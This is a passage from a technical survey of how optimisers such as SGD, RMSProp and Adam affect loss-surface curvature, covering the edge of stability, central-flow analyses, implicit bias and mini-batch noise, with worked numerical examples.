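
Some studies replace raw sharpness with the trace of the Hessian, the sum of its eigenvalues, which reflects the average curvature. Both measures can change while the network's function stays the same, as they do along the curve of minima of the loss ½(1 − xy)².

Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, try to avoid this problem by measuring curvature relative to the Fisher information matrix G. This matrix describes how strongly the network's predicted probabilities respond to changes in the weights. Their measure is the trace of G⁻¹H, which in theory stays the same when a change of weights leaves the function intact. In practice they use only the diagonal entries and compute

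Σ Hᵢᵢ / (Gᵢᵢ + λ)

where the small constant λ, called damping, prevents division by numbers close to zero. With this approximation the measure is no longer fully independent of how the weights are scaled.

They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs and a fully connected network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, for 20 epochs. All the runs in this table used batches of 128, and the values are averages over three random seeds:

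| Data and optimiser | Test accuracy | Hessian trace | Fisher measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SGD | 80.3% | 825.7 | 386,247 |
| CIFAR-10, Adam | 79.4% | 1,157.7 | 226,738 |
| MNIST, SGD | 98.1% | 24.6 | 12,285 |
| MNIST, Adam | 98.0% | 7.8 | 3,895 |

On CIFAR-10, Adam's solution was 40% sharper than SGD's by the trace but 41% flatter by the Fisher measure. On MNIST, Adam's was flatter by both. Adam's trace on CIFAR-10 also falls within the range that SGD covers at other batch sizes, from 299 with batches of 32 to 1,659 with batches of 512. Ahmed and colleagues do not give Adam's step size, so it is unclear how its speed compared with SGD's.

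The Fisher measure may not add much to the trace here. On MNIST it was between 485 and 500 times the trace for both optimisers and every batch size. The formula gives a constant ratio like this when the damping outweighs the Fisher entries, in which case the measure is just a rescaled trace.

Without damping, the diagonal measure would not distinguish between solutions of the MNIST network. The output of a plain ReLU network is linear in any single weight until a neuron switches on or off. With cross-entropy loss, this means each diagonal entry of the Hessian equals the matching entry of the exact Fisher matrix, so every ratio is 1 and the sum counts the weights that affect the output. Differences between runs therefore come from the damping and from errors in estimating the entries. If the same holds roughly for the CIFAR-10 network, Adam's lower Fisher value is weak evidence that its solution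 is flatter in any useful sense.

SGD and Adam may reduce different kinds of curvature. Li, Wen and Lyu proved in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) that when the training labels contain random noise, SGD reduces the trace of the Hessian, while Adam reduces the sum of the square roots of its diagonal entries. The next section covers this result.

Adam's sharpest direction can also involve very few weights. Marjankowska, Modugno and Barucca (2026), in *Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization*, trained a small fully connected network of about 90,000 weights on MNIST and on a similar set of clothing images. They summed the fourth powers of the top Hessian eigenvector's entries, which gives about 1/k when the vector is spread evenly over k weights. With Adam the sum was about 0.1, equivalent to an even spread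 over ten weights. With SGD it fell toward the value for a vector spread over the whole network. The contrast held for most step sizes and batch sizes but not in full-batch training.

Adam can shorten the steps of ten weights without slowing down the others, so a sharp direction of this kind hinders Adam much less than it hinders plain gradient descent.

### Language models

The comparisons on language models are mostly between adaptive methods. Shin and colleagues trained a small GPT-style model on WikiText-2 with several optimisers, but not with SGD. AdamW ended with a sharpness of 836, compared with 319 for Sophia-H. The ranking reversed for the trace, which was about 31,600 for AdamW and 55,200 for Sophia-H. AdamW's solution therefore had higher curvature in its sharpest direction but lower total curvature.

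*Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM* (2025) compares AdamW with methods that explicitly seek flat regions, including sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which computes each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher. All these methods ended with lower sharpness and trace than AdamW. SAM had the lowest sharpness but did worse than AdamW on validation data. Flatter solutions than AdamW's therefore exist for these models, but the comparison doesn't show whether SGD would find them.

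Jacobs and colleagues made a more direct comparison by fine-tuning BERT-base, a pretrained language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. After a search over step sizes, Adam reached 86.0% validation accuracy at η = 0.00007 and SGD reached 84.8% at η = 0.1, a step size about 1,400 times larger. At Adam's step size, SGD averaged only 43.9%. As in the vision experiments, they emphasise Adam's smaller number of negative eigenvalues. The model trained for only five epochs from weights that were already good, so this result provides little evidence about sharpness after pretraining from scratch.

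### Weight decay and normalisation layers

Weight decay can reverse the usual ranking. *Dynamic Momentum Recalibration in Online Gradient Learning* (2026) compares eight optimisers on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs. AdamW ended with very low Hessian eigenvalues and trace, but its test accuracy was about 4% lower than the other methods'. The paper attributes this to AdamW's form of weight decay and reports similar results when other optimisers used it.

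Adam's original form of weight decay adds a multiple of the weight, γw, to the gradient, and the preconditioner then divides both by √ν. If √ν is 0.001 for some weight, its decay becomes 1,000 times stronger. AdamW applies the decay directly, so √ν does not affect it. The same decay strength can therefore have very different effects in the two forms. In one set of experiments by Jacobs and colleagues, which replaced each weight with a product of two numbers, a ResNet-20 trained with a decay strength of 0.1 reached 89.8% accuracy with AdamW and 64.4% with the original form.

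Decay also affects sharpness directly in networks with normalisation layers, which rescale a layer's outputs to a standard size. Multiplying the weights before such a layer by a constant c leaves the loss unchanged, so L(cw) = L(w). Differentiating twice gives

H(cw) = H(w)/c²

Doubling these weights cuts their curvature to a quarter without changing the function the network computes. An optimiser that leaves the weights larger can therefore end at a lower raw sharpness without finding a different solution. This may be why AdamW's solution looked so flat in the ResNet-18 experiment, if its weight decay was the weaker of the two.

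Even without weight decay, Adam and gradient descent change the scale of the weights differently. When the loss does not depend on the scale, the gradient is perpendicular to the weights, so each step of plain gradient descent makes them longer:

‖w − ηg‖² = ‖w‖² + η²‖g‖²

Adam's rescaled step is generally not perpendicular to the weights, so it can make them longer or shorter. Comparing sharpness fairly on a normalised network would require setting the weights to the same length first.

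### When training stops

The stopping rule matters most with cross-entropy loss, where sharpness falls late in training because the factor p(1 − p) shrinks as p, the probability of the correct class, approaches 1. An example with a loss of 0.1 has p = 0.905 and a factor of 0.086. At a loss of 0.01, the factor is 0.0099, so sharpness would be about a ninth as large if the output's sensitivity to the weights stayed the same.

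Training for a fixed number of steps can therefore make the faster optimiser's solution look flatter, because that optimiser reaches a lower loss. Marjankowska and colleagues trained every network for 100,000 steps, and Adam reached the lowest training loss. Ahmed and colleagues also used runs of fixed length on MNIST, which could explain why Adam's solutions looked flatter than SGD's there. Cohen and colleagues avoided this problem in their sweeps of η and β2 by measuring sharpness at the same training loss in every run.

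## Do adaptive methods reduce curvature in their own way?

Adaptive methods do reduce curvature in their own way, at least in full-batch training. RMSProp oscillates at its stability limit, and the oscillation pushes the weights toward lower curvature, as in plain gradient descent. This push does not cap raw sharpness, which can still rise while the push is acting. An analysis of Adam that assumes small steps and no oscillation finds a push toward higher curvature, but it mostly applies before training reaches the stability limit.

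### A single adaptive step size

Cohen and colleagues begin their central-flow analysis of adaptive methods with Scalar RMSProp, a simplified method that divides the whole gradient by one number:

νₜ = β2 νₜ₋₁ + (1 − β2) ‖∇L(wₜ)‖²

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − (η/√νₜ) ∇L(wₜ)

Every weight has the same effective step size, η/√ν. If β2 = 1, ν never changes and the method is plain gradient descent. If β2 = 0, every step has length η, and the method is normalised gradient descent.

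The method is stable while ηS/√ν is below 2. Above this limit the weights oscillate along the sharpest direction with some variance σ², and the oscillation restores stability in the two ways already seen in Adam. It lowers S, and it raises ν, because the average squared gradient grows from ‖∇L‖² to ‖∇L‖² + S²σ². The central flow includes both effects:

dw/dt = −(η/√ν) [∇L + ½σ²∇S]

dν/dt = ((1 − β2)/β2) [‖∇L‖² + S²σ² − ν]

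As with gradient descent, only one value of σ² keeps the run at its limit. Using α = −∇L · ∇S for the strength of progressive sharpening and β = ‖∇S‖², as before, that value is

σ² = [β2 α + (1 − β2)(S²/4 − ‖∇L‖²/η²)] / [½β2 β + (1 − β2) S²/η²]

The numerator contains the two effects that push the run over its limit, progressive sharpening and the decay of ν. The denominator contains the two effects of oscillation that bring it back, the fall in S (the term ½β2β) and the growth of ν (the term (1 − β2)S²/η²).

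This quantifies a guess from the 2022 experiments, that the preconditioner provides most of the stabilisation when η or β2 is small. At the same weights, making η ten times smaller multiplies the term for ν by 100, as does lowering β2 from 0.999 to 0.9. The term for S barely changes in either case.

### What the learning rate controls

At the edge of stability ηS/√ν equals 2, so the effective step size is

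η/√ν = 2/S

Scalar RMSProp's effective step averages 2/S, where S is the sharpness. This is the largest stable step for gradient descent at the current weights. If the sharpness is 400, the effective step averages 0.005 whether η is 0.001 or 0.01, because ν adjusts to compensate. An optimiser could also compute S directly and set its step to 2/S, but that takes extra computation at every step, while scalar RMSProp needs only one gradient per step.

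Substituting 2/S into the flow removes ν:

dw/dt = −(2/S) [∇L + ½σ²∇S]

The settings η and β2 now appear only in σ², so they control only the strength of the sharpness penalty. Cohen and colleagues proved that a larger η never weakens the penalty, even when several eigenvalues are at the limit. At β2 = 0, σ² = η²/4 − ‖∇L‖²/S². The subtracted term is usually small, so σ² ≈ η²/4. At β2 = 1, σ² is 2α/β, the value for gradient descent.

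We can reuse the two-weight example from the gradient descent flow, with −∇L = (3, 4) and ∇S = (0, 2), assuming S is large enough that σ² ≈ η²/4. Without a penalty, the weights would move in the direction (3, 4). Multiplying the last column by 2/S gives the actual rate, and the values of η are large only to keep the arithmetic simple.

| η | σ² | Direction of motion | Sharpness | Rate at which the loss falls |
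|---|---|---|---|---|
| no penalty | 0 | (3, 4) | rises | 25 |
| 2 | 1 | (3, 3) | rises more slowly | 21 |
| 4 | 4 | (3, 0) | stays level | 9 |
| 6 | 9 | (3, −5) | falls | −11 |

With gradient descent, σ² would be 4 here whatever the step size, because the oscillation grows until it cancels the rise in sharpness. With normalised gradient descent, η fixes the size of the oscillation, so the sharpness rises when the oscillation is too small to cancel that rise and falls when it is larger than needed. The rise does not stop at any particular sharpness. In the last row the penalty is strong enough to increase the loss, which happens in this example whenever η exceeds 5 but never happens along the central flow of gradient descent.

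As β2 goes from 0 to 1, σ² moves steadily from about η²/4 to 2α/β, which is 4 in the example. A larger β2 therefore strengthens the penalty when η is below 4 and weakens it when η is above 4. In the 2022 experiments, which varied β2 at η = 0.0001, Adam ended at sharper solutions when β2 was small, as this rule predicts for small learning rates.

### Acceleration via regularisation

The penalty uses up part of each step, so it slows training at first. But the step size is 2/S, so a run that has reached a flatter region can take longer steps. At η = 2 in the table, the loss falls at a rate of 21 instead of 25. If the gradients stay the same, the loss falls faster with the penalty than without it once the penalty has made the sharpness more than 16% lower.

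Cohen and colleagues call this mechanism acceleration via regularisation. They tested it by training their Mamba network, a sequence model, on the same sorting task as before. From one starting point they ran Scalar RMSProp at two learning rates, the two matching central flows, and a flow that kept the step size of 2/S but dropped the penalty. The flows with a stronger penalty trained more slowly at first but later overtook the others, because they had reached regions where they could take larger steps. The flow without the penalty passed through sharper regions and was slower in the long run.

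In Scalar RMSProp at the edge of stability, raising the learning rate lengthens the steps only indirectly. It strengthens the penalty on curvature, which leads training to flatter regions, where the steps grow longer.

### A step size for each weight

RMSProp keeps a separate νᵢ for each weight, so its stability condition is H ⪯ 2Q, where Q is the scaled preconditioner with diagonal entries qᵢ = √νᵢ/η, ignoring ε. A matrix Σ again describes the oscillation.

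In Scalar RMSProp, the sharpness alone determines ν at the edge. In RMSProp, many different sets of step sizes could keep the same point stable, so ν depends partly on the history of the run. Cohen and colleagues found that this dependence fades. They trained a ResNet on part of CIFAR-10 with η = 0.00002 and β2 = 0.99, and the run reached the edge just before step 500. Soon afterwards, ν closely matched the value it would have settled at if the weights had stayed fixed, and the match held as the weights moved.

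They proved that this settled value is unique and solves a convex optimisation problem. With gᵢ for the gradient of weight i at the average position, the problem is

minimise tr(Q) + (1/η²) Σᵢ gᵢ²/qᵢ  subject to H ⪯ 2Q

Without the constraint, each qᵢ could be chosen separately to minimise qᵢ + gᵢ²/(η²qᵢ). The minimum is at qᵢ = |gᵢ|/η, which makes the step size η/|gᵢ| and moves the weight by η at each step. RMSProp does this when gradients are steady and there is no oscillation. The constraint raises some of the qᵢ until no direction is unstable. Because tr(Q) is the sum of the reciprocals of the step sizes, minimising it makes their harmonic mean as large as stability allows.

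The oscillation enforces the constraint. Averaged over the oscillation, the squared gradient of weight i is gᵢ² + (4νᵢ/η²)Σᵢᵢ. Setting this equal to νᵢ gives

Σᵢᵢ = (η²/4)(1 − gᵢ²/νᵢ)

A weight whose νᵢ comes entirely from its steady gradient does not oscillate. If νᵢ comes almost entirely from oscillation, the weight swings about η/2 to each side, as on the parabola in the section on Adam's stability limit.

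RMSProp computes its step sizes from gradients alone, but once the gradients oscillate, the step sizes also reflect the Hessian. If Q could be any matrix and H had no negative eigenvalues, the Q with the smallest trace would be H/2. The weights would then move in the direction of Newton's method, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse Hessian.

The sum Σᵢ gᵢ²/qᵢ in the problem is the rate at which the loss falls with those step sizes, so minimising it slows training. Cohen and colleagues compared three choices of step sizes at points along the flow. The loss fell fastest with the step sizes that minimise tr(Q) alone. RMSProp's step sizes were usually better than a single step size of 2/S for every weight, but not always, especially at small η. As η grows, the factor 1/η² shrinks and RMSProp's choice approaches the one that minimises tr(Q) alone.

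### Which kind of curvature RMSProp penalises

Let Q̂ be the diagonal matrix of least trace that satisfies H ⪯ 2Q̂. When η is large and β2 is small, the central flow of RMSProp simplifies to

dw/dt = −Q̂⁻¹ [∇L + (η²/4) ∇tr(Q̂)]

The learning rate again affects only the penalty. Doubling η doubles the oscillation and quadruples ν, which leaves the step sizes η/√ν unchanged. In *Understanding Adaptive Optimizers with Central Flows*, a talk on this work, Damian (2026) says the main role of η is to control the penalty.

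The loss ½(1 − xy)² shows how tr(Q̂) compares with sharpness. At a minimum, the Hessian is vvᵀ with v = (y, x), and the stability condition becomes y²/(2q₁) + x²/(2q₂) ≤ 1. The smallest q₁ + q₂ that satisfies it has q₁ = |y|(|x| + |y|)/2 and q₂ = |x|(|x| + |y|)/2, so

tr(Q̂) = (|x| + |y|)²/2

| | At (1, 1) | At (4, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness | 2 | 16.06 |
| tr(Q̂) | 2 | 9.03 |
| RMSProp's step sizes for x and y | 1 and 1 | 1.88 and 0.12 |
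| Largest stable gradient descent step | 1 | 0.12 |

At the sharp minimum, RMSProp shortens the steps for y about as much as gradient descent would have to, but x can take steps fifteen times longer. The penalty still favours (1, 1), though by a smaller factor than sharpness does. tr(Q̂) equals S/2 + 1 everywhere on the curve of minima, so on this loss, moving along the curve to lower the trace also lowers the sharpness.

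RMSProp's implicit penalty keeps reducing curvature even after the network fits its data. Near the curve xy = 1, with x and y positive, RMSProp rescales the loss gradient so that it moves both weights by the same amount, which leaves x − y unchanged. The penalty lowers x by η²/(2y) per step and y by η²/(2x), so x − y shrinks by a fraction of about η²/2 at each step. It halves in about 140 steps at η = 0.1 and about 14,000 steps at η = 0.01. Gradient descent at η = 0.1 can settle at (4, 0.25), but RMSProp cannot, because its oscillation always starts again. It drifts toward (1, 1) instead, as long as ε is negligible and the learning rate does not decay to zero.

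This calculation requires ν to adapt quickly compared with the drift, but β2 must not be too close to zero. At β2 = 0, RMSProp moves each weight by exactly η in the direction opposite to its gradient. In this example, both weights would then always move by the same amount, so x − y would never change. Cohen and colleagues expect their flow to break down as β2 approaches zero.

In larger networks, tr(Q̂) can vary widely at the same sharpness. For any Hessian of the form vvᵀ, the sharpness is the sum of the squares of the entries of v, while tr(Q̂) is half the square of the sum of their absolute values. If the sharpness is 100 and the sharp direction involves a single weight, tr(Q̂) is 50. If the direction is spread evenly over 10,000 weights, tr(Q̂) is 500,000. The penalty is therefore much larger for sharp directions that involve many weights.

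Mini-batch noise may be a better explanation than such a penalty for why Adam's sharpest direction involved so few weights in Marjankowska and colleagues' experiments. The contrast with SGD disappeared in their full-batch runs, and the central flow describes only full-batch training.

### Removing the penalty

Cohen and colleagues tested the penalty in RMSProp on the same ResNet. They compared RMSProp and its central flow with a modified flow that sets the third derivatives of the loss to zero, which removes the force toward lower curvature but keeps the adaptive step sizes. The modified flow moved into increasingly sharp regions, took smaller steps and trained more slowly, while the original flow stayed in regions of lower curvature.

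This is the most direct evidence that RMSProp reduces curvature, because the two flows differ only in the penalty. However, the evidence is about differential equations, and the penalty can't be switched off in RMSProp itself because it comes from the same oscillation that sets the step sizes. The flow with the penalty predicted RMSProp's smoothed loss curves on six small architectures, but it tracked RMSProp's weights somewhat less closely than the flow for gradient descent tracked gradient descent's weights.

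This result is compatible with the 2022 experiments, which found that raw sharpness rises under Adam. Those experiments compared Adam with momentum, whose sharpness has a fixed ceiling at a given step size, whereas the ablation compared RMSProp with and without the penalty. RMSProp can therefore end sharper than gradient descent but flatter than it would have been without its oscillation.

The curvature penalty also weakens as the learning rate η shrinks. In RMSProp, the oscillation of each weight has a variance of at most η²/4 once ν has settled, so a learning rate ten times smaller makes the penalty up to 100 times weaker. Progressive sharpening then raises curvature more easily, and ν grows to keep training stable. This fits the finding that Adam ended at sharper solutions when η was small.

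### Adding momentum and noise

The flows above have no momentum. Regis and Chewi derived a central flow for Adam in which the curvature penalty appears wherever the loss gradient does, so momentum averages the two. The penalty keeps the same form, but the stability condition becomes H ⪯ 2cQ, with c = (1 + β1)/(1 − β1), which is 19 at β1 = 0.9. They also derived a version for AdamW and tested it on a fully connected network with η = 0.00001 and the usual β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999. The flow kept the preconditioned sharpness at the correct value and followed AdamW's weights more closely than a flow that leaves out the oscillation.

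Their equations imply that momentum weakens the penalty. Gradients that alternate in sign largely cancel in the momentum average, so in a settled oscillation each weight swings by η/(2c) instead of η/2. At β1 = 0.9, c is 19 and the swing is η/38. In the limit where oscillation dominates ν, the penalty changes from (η²/4)∇tr(Q̂) to (η²/(4c²))∇tr(Q̂), which is 361 times smaller. Momentum also allows steps 19 times larger, so at the same η the loss gradient moves the weights 19 times faster than in RMSProp, and the penalty moves them 19 times more slowly. RMSProp experiments may therefore overstate how much Adam reduces curvature at the same learning rate.

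These flows do not yet include mini-batch noise. Cohen (2026) notes in the talk *How Does Gradient Descent Work?* that the random fluctuations of SGD also penalise curvature and can keep sharpness below 2/η. Damian lists a central flow for SGD as an open problem.

### The small-step analysis of Adam

In *On the Implicit Bias of Adam*, Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida (2023) analysed Adam and RMSProp using backward error analysis, the method Barrett and Dherin used to derive gradient descent's implicit penalty on the gradient norm. They found that in full-batch training with typical settings, Adam's correction has the opposite effect and favours regions with larger gradients.

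This happens because Adam's two running averages include old gradients. The values in an average with decay rate β are β/(1 − β) steps old on average, which is 9 steps at β1 = 0.9 and 999 steps at β2 = 0.999. While training is smooth, Adam moves each weight by about η per step against the sign of its gradient. Each step then changes the gradient of weight j by −η ∂ⱼ‖∇L‖₁, where ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all the gradients, so an older gradient differs from the current one by a multiple of ∂ⱼ‖∇L‖₁.

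The old gradients in the momentum average add a multiple of this term to the update, and this acts as a penalty on ‖∇L‖₁. The old gradients in ν enter through division, so they subtract a multiple. When ε is small, Adam's update direction is approximately that of the modified loss

L + η [β1/(1 − β1) − β2/(1 − β2)] ‖∇L‖₁

with each weight's gradient divided by the absolute value of its original gradient. The sign of the bracket depends on which average has the longer memory:

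| β1 | β2 | Factor on ‖∇L‖₁ at η = 0.001 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.999 | −0.99 | favours larger gradients |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | −0.01 | favours larger gradients |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | +0.08 | favours smaller gradients |

With Adam's default settings, ν changes much more slowly than the momentum average, so the factor is negative. Cattaneo and colleagues place ε inside the square root. If ε is much larger than the squared gradients, ν hardly matters, and Adam behaves like gradient descent with momentum and penalises the squared gradient norm. The paper suggests that this may happen late in training.

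They measure flatness by how much the loss can rise when the weights shift slightly, rather than by the Hessian's top eigenvalue. If each weight moves by at most r, the loss can rise by about r‖∇L‖₁, so a bias toward larger ‖∇L‖₁ is a bias toward places where a small shift can raise the loss more. At an exact minimum, however, ‖∇L‖₁ is zero whatever the curvature, so this approximation cannot distinguish a flat minimum from a sharp one.

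On the xy loss, the two analyses push the same quantity in opposite directions. Near the curve of minima,

‖∇L‖₁ = |xy − 1| (|x| + |y|) and tr(Q̂) ≈ (|x| + |y|)²/2

At a given error, the small-step correction pushes Adam toward larger |x| + |y|, which means sharper minima, while the oscillation at the edge of stability pushes it toward smaller |x| + |y|. Cattaneo and colleagues ran Adam on a close relative of this loss, ½(3/2 − 2θ₁θ₂)², and the paths bent as their theory predicts. Raising β2 moved the paths toward larger ‖∇L‖₁, and raising β1 moved them toward smaller ‖∇L‖₁.

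They also trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with full-batch Adam for at least 2,000 to 3,000 epochs. With β1 = 0.99, raising β2 increased ‖∇L‖₁ and lowered test accuracy. With β2 = 0.999, raising β1 reduced ‖∇L‖₁ and raised test accuracy. A convolutional network and a vision transformer gave similar results.

### Why the two analyses differ

Backward error analysis breaks down at the edge of stability for Adam, as it does for gradient descent. It assumes that a gradient from 100 steps ago differs from the current one only by a small, steady change, which is false once the weights oscillate. Cattaneo and colleagues also note that their assumption of bounded derivatives is doubtful near the edge. They kept β1 and β2 fairly close together in their experiments to limit spikes in the loss.

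The central flow leaves out the gradient-norm corrections derived from backward error analysis, which were small for gradient descent in Cohen and colleagues' tests. It adds a curvature penalty only at the edge of stability.

Both theories cover training before the edge of stability. In that phase, the central flow of RMSProp has no curvature penalty, but it has a separate equation for ν, in which ν lags behind the squared gradient by β2/(1 − β2) steps. The same lag produces the negative factor in the small-step analysis. RMSProp can therefore favour larger gradients early in training and lower curvature once it begins to oscillate.

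How much each effect matters depends on when a run reaches the edge of stability. RMSProp usually reaches it sooner than gradient descent because its steps lengthen as the gradients shrink. Cohen and colleagues report that RMSProp usually gets there early in training, so the push toward lower curvature is the relevant effect for most of a typical full-batch run. With a very small learning rate, a run can stay below the edge for much longer, so the small-step correction applies to more of the run.

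The ResNet-50 experiments are consistent with both accounts, because the edge-of-stability account also predicts that ‖∇L‖₁ falls as β1 rises. Raising β1 from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the limit on preconditioned sharpness about tenfold, so the run can stay stable with a much smaller ν. The oscillating gradients that maintain ν can then be smaller too, even if the weights are no flatter.

The results for β2 are harder to reconcile. Cattaneo and colleagues found lower test accuracy with a larger β2, but Cohen and colleagues found flatter solutions and lower test error when they trained a Wide ResNet with a larger β2. The experiments differ in network, dataset and β1, any of which could matter. In the formula for Scalar RMSProp, the penalty can also grow or shrink with β2, depending on η. Cattaneo and colleagues measured the gradient norm and not the Hessian, so we can't tell from their runs whether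 the less accurate networks were also sharper.

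## What does mini-batch noise change for SGD and for Adam?

Mini-batch noise keeps SGD at lower sharpness than full-batch gradient descent reaches with the same step size. Near a minimum, it also moves both SGD and Adam slowly along the minimiser manifold, usually toward lower curvature, though the two optimisers reduce different measures of curvature. Unevenly distributed noise can instead push SGD toward sharper solutions.

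### Minima that SGD cannot stay in

Take a single weight x and suppose that every training example has its minimum at x = 0, so that example i has the loss ½hᵢx². The loss on a batch is ½hx², where h is the average curvature of the examples in the batch, and one SGD step multiplies x by 1 − ηh. This factor varies because h varies between batches. If h has mean a and variance σ², a step multiplies x² on average by

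(1 − ηa)² + η²σ²

The result is below 1, and SGD is stable, when

a + σ²/a < 2/η

Full-batch gradient descent requires only a < 2/η. Wu, Ma and E analysed the stability of SGD along these lines in 2018. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues, 2026) obtains the same condition as a special case of a formula for momentum.

The extra term excludes minima where the examples disagree about the curvature. Suppose every example has curvature 10 at minimum A, while at minimum B half the examples have curvature 20 and the other half have none. The average is 10 at both. The table shows a + σ²/a when each batch is a random sample from a large dataset:

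| Batch size | Minimum A | Minimum B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 15 |
| 4 | 10 | 12.5 |
| Full batch | 10 | 10 |

At η = 0.15 the threshold is 13.3. Full-batch descent multiplies x by −0.5 at each step and converges to either minimum. SGD with single examples does the same at A, but at B it multiplies x by −2 on half the steps and leaves it unchanged on the rest. On average, x² then grows by a factor of 2.5 per step, so SGD moves away from B.

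Increasing the batch size to b divides the variance by about b. The stability limit is therefore the same as for a run that takes full-batch steps but replaces about one in every b with a single-example step. Those rare steps can still matter a great deal. For example, if each of 1,000 examples has curvature 1,000 in its own direction, the full-batch curvature in each of those directions is only 1, but a + σ²/a is about 11 with batches of 100.

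This analysis shows which minima SGD can settle in when the network fits every example, but not whether training comes anywhere near the limit.

### The edge of stochastic stability

In experiments, SGD does reach a limit of this kind, but one set by the curvature of individual batches. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, define Batch Sharpness using the gradient g and the Hessian H of the loss on a random batch:

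Batch Sharpness = E[gᵀHg] / E[‖g‖²]

E is the average over batches. On a quadratic, an SGD step changes the loss of its own batch by −η‖g‖² + ½η²gᵀHg, so on average a step raises that loss exactly when Batch Sharpness exceeds 2/η. Lee and Jang's earlier measure, from *A new characterization of the edge of stability*, also uses batch gradients but combines them with the full-batch Hessian.

Andreyev and Beneventano trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a ResNet on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared error. At every batch size, Batch Sharpness rose to 2/η and stayed there. Raw sharpness stopped rising at about the same time but at a lower level, and smaller batches made that level lower still. They call this regime the edge of stochastic stability.

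SGD's loss can oscillate even when SGD is not at an edge of stability. With a constant step size, SGD keeps oscillating on a quadratic where it is stable, because each batch pulls it toward a slightly different point. To tell the two cases apart, *Edge of (Stochastic) Stability made simple* (Beneventano, 2026) recommends restarting from a saved checkpoint with a slightly larger step or smaller batch. A stable run will oscillate only a little more, but a run at the edge will jump away and its loss will spike.

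The 2024 experiments passed this test. Once Batch Sharpness had reached 2/η, increasing the step size or shrinking the batch caused a spike, after which Batch Sharpness settled at the threshold again and raw sharpness ended lower. Cutting the step size or enlarging the batch restarted progressive sharpening. The batch-size changes are especially informative because they don't alter the full-batch loss surface or its raw sharpness, so the run would not have reacted to them if raw sharpness determined stability.

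Andreyev and Beneventano also state a theorem that SGD diverges on the quadratic approximation when Batch Sharpness is clearly above 2/η, but this cannot hold for every quadratic. In the one-weight loss, if h is 1 on nine batches out of ten and 10 on the tenth, Batch Sharpness is 9.3 and a + σ²/a is 5.7. At η = 0.3, 2/η is 6.7, which is below Batch Sharpness, yet x² still shrinks by 16% per step on average. The evidence that Batch Sharpness settles at 2/η in networks is therefore stronger than the theory explaining why.

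### How far below 2/η raw sharpness settles

*SGD at the Edge of Stability* measured sharpness on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at η = 0.01, where the threshold is 200. The tanh network from the 2021 experiments settled at 207.8 with full batches, 207.4 with batches of 1,000 and 190.8 with batches of 50. A convolutional network settled at about 202 with full batches and 131 with batches of 50.

The paper explains the gap by adding noise to the self-stabilisation equations. As before, x is the displacement along the top eigenvector, y is the sharpness minus 2/η, α is the strength of progressive sharpening and β is the strength of the push back. The noise adds a random term to each step along the top eigenvector. If the gradient noise in that direction has variance s², then

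average of x² after a step = (1 + ηy)² · (average of x² before) + η²s²

For the sharpness to stay level, the average of x² must still be 2α/β, as it is without noise. Because the noise now supplies part of the oscillation, the steps themselves must shrink it slightly, which requires a negative y. Solving for y gives

sharpness ≈ 2/η − ηβs²/(4α)

With α = β = 1 and η = 0.01, a noise variance of 4,000 lowers the sharpness from 200 to 190. The variance is proportional to 1/b, so the formula predicts that this gap is too. In the tanh network, the gap scaled as b^−1.27, reasonably close to the predicted b^−1. The test covers only how the gap changes with batch size, because the gap's absolute size depends on α, which is hard to measure.

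Andreyev and Beneventano disagree with parts of this account. They found no single power law relating the gap to the batch size across their architectures and step sizes. They also found that the final sharpness depends on the run's history. When they cut the step size mid-run, sharpness rose again but stayed lower than in a run that used the small step size throughout.

An experiment by Andreyev and Beneventano also raises doubts about the mechanism. They compared SGD at a batch size of 16 with full-batch descent plus artificial noise. Randomly reweighting the examples held sharpness well below 2/η, but adding Gaussian noise to the gradient did not. Reweighting changes both the gradient and the curvature at each step, while the formula includes only gradient noise. The result suggests that differences in curvature between batches account for much of the gap. It doesn't refute the formula,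 because the Gaussian noise was either equally strong in all directions or independent for each weight, and either kind may put little variance along the top eigenvector.

### Momentum with small batches

Full-batch momentum raises the stability limit, but with small batches this advantage disappears. In the older convention, which adds gradients without the factor 1 − β1, Andreyev and colleagues derive for one weight the stability condition

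a/(1 + β1) + σ²/(a(1 − β1)) < 2/η

When all batches have the same curvature, the limit on a is the familiar (2 + 2β1)/η. When the variance dominates, the limit applies instead to σ²/a, which can be at most 2(1 − β1)/η.

Batch Sharpness followed the same pattern in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. At η = 0.004 and β1 = 0.9 the limits are:

| Setting | Limit |
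|---|---|
| Plain SGD, any batch size | 500 |
| Momentum, small batches | 50 |
| Momentum, large batches | 950 |

On 8,000 images, a "small" batch had at most about 16 examples, and much ordinary CIFAR-10 training falls between the two regimes. Raising β1 from 0.9 to 0.95 midway through a small-batch run made the loss spike, just as a larger step would.

Small-batch momentum affects stability here as a larger step would, and does not in itself favour flat regions. With β1 = 0.9, the older convention makes the effective step ten times larger, and plain SGD with a step of 0.04 also has a sharpness limit of 50. With batches of 4, SGD with and without momentum settled at about the same raw sharpness when their effective steps matched, although they followed different paths.

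### Label noise and the drift of SGD

Noise can move the weights even after the network has fitted its data. The simplest case is label noise, in which the training procedure adds a fresh random error to the target at every step, so the gradient never settles to zero.

Consider squared error with one output f and a random error of variance δ² at each step. At a perfect fit, the gradient is the error times ∇f, up to sign. The covariance of the gradient noise is therefore δ²H, where H is the Hessian. Along an eigenvector with curvature λ, SGD updates its displacement x from the manifold by

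x → (1 − ηλ)x + noise of variance η²δ²λ

The variance of the weights in each curved direction settles at ηδ²/(2 − ηλ), or about ηδ²/2 for small steps. Steeper directions receive more noise, but the gradient also pulls the weights back harder there, so the weights fluctuate by about the same amount in every curved direction.

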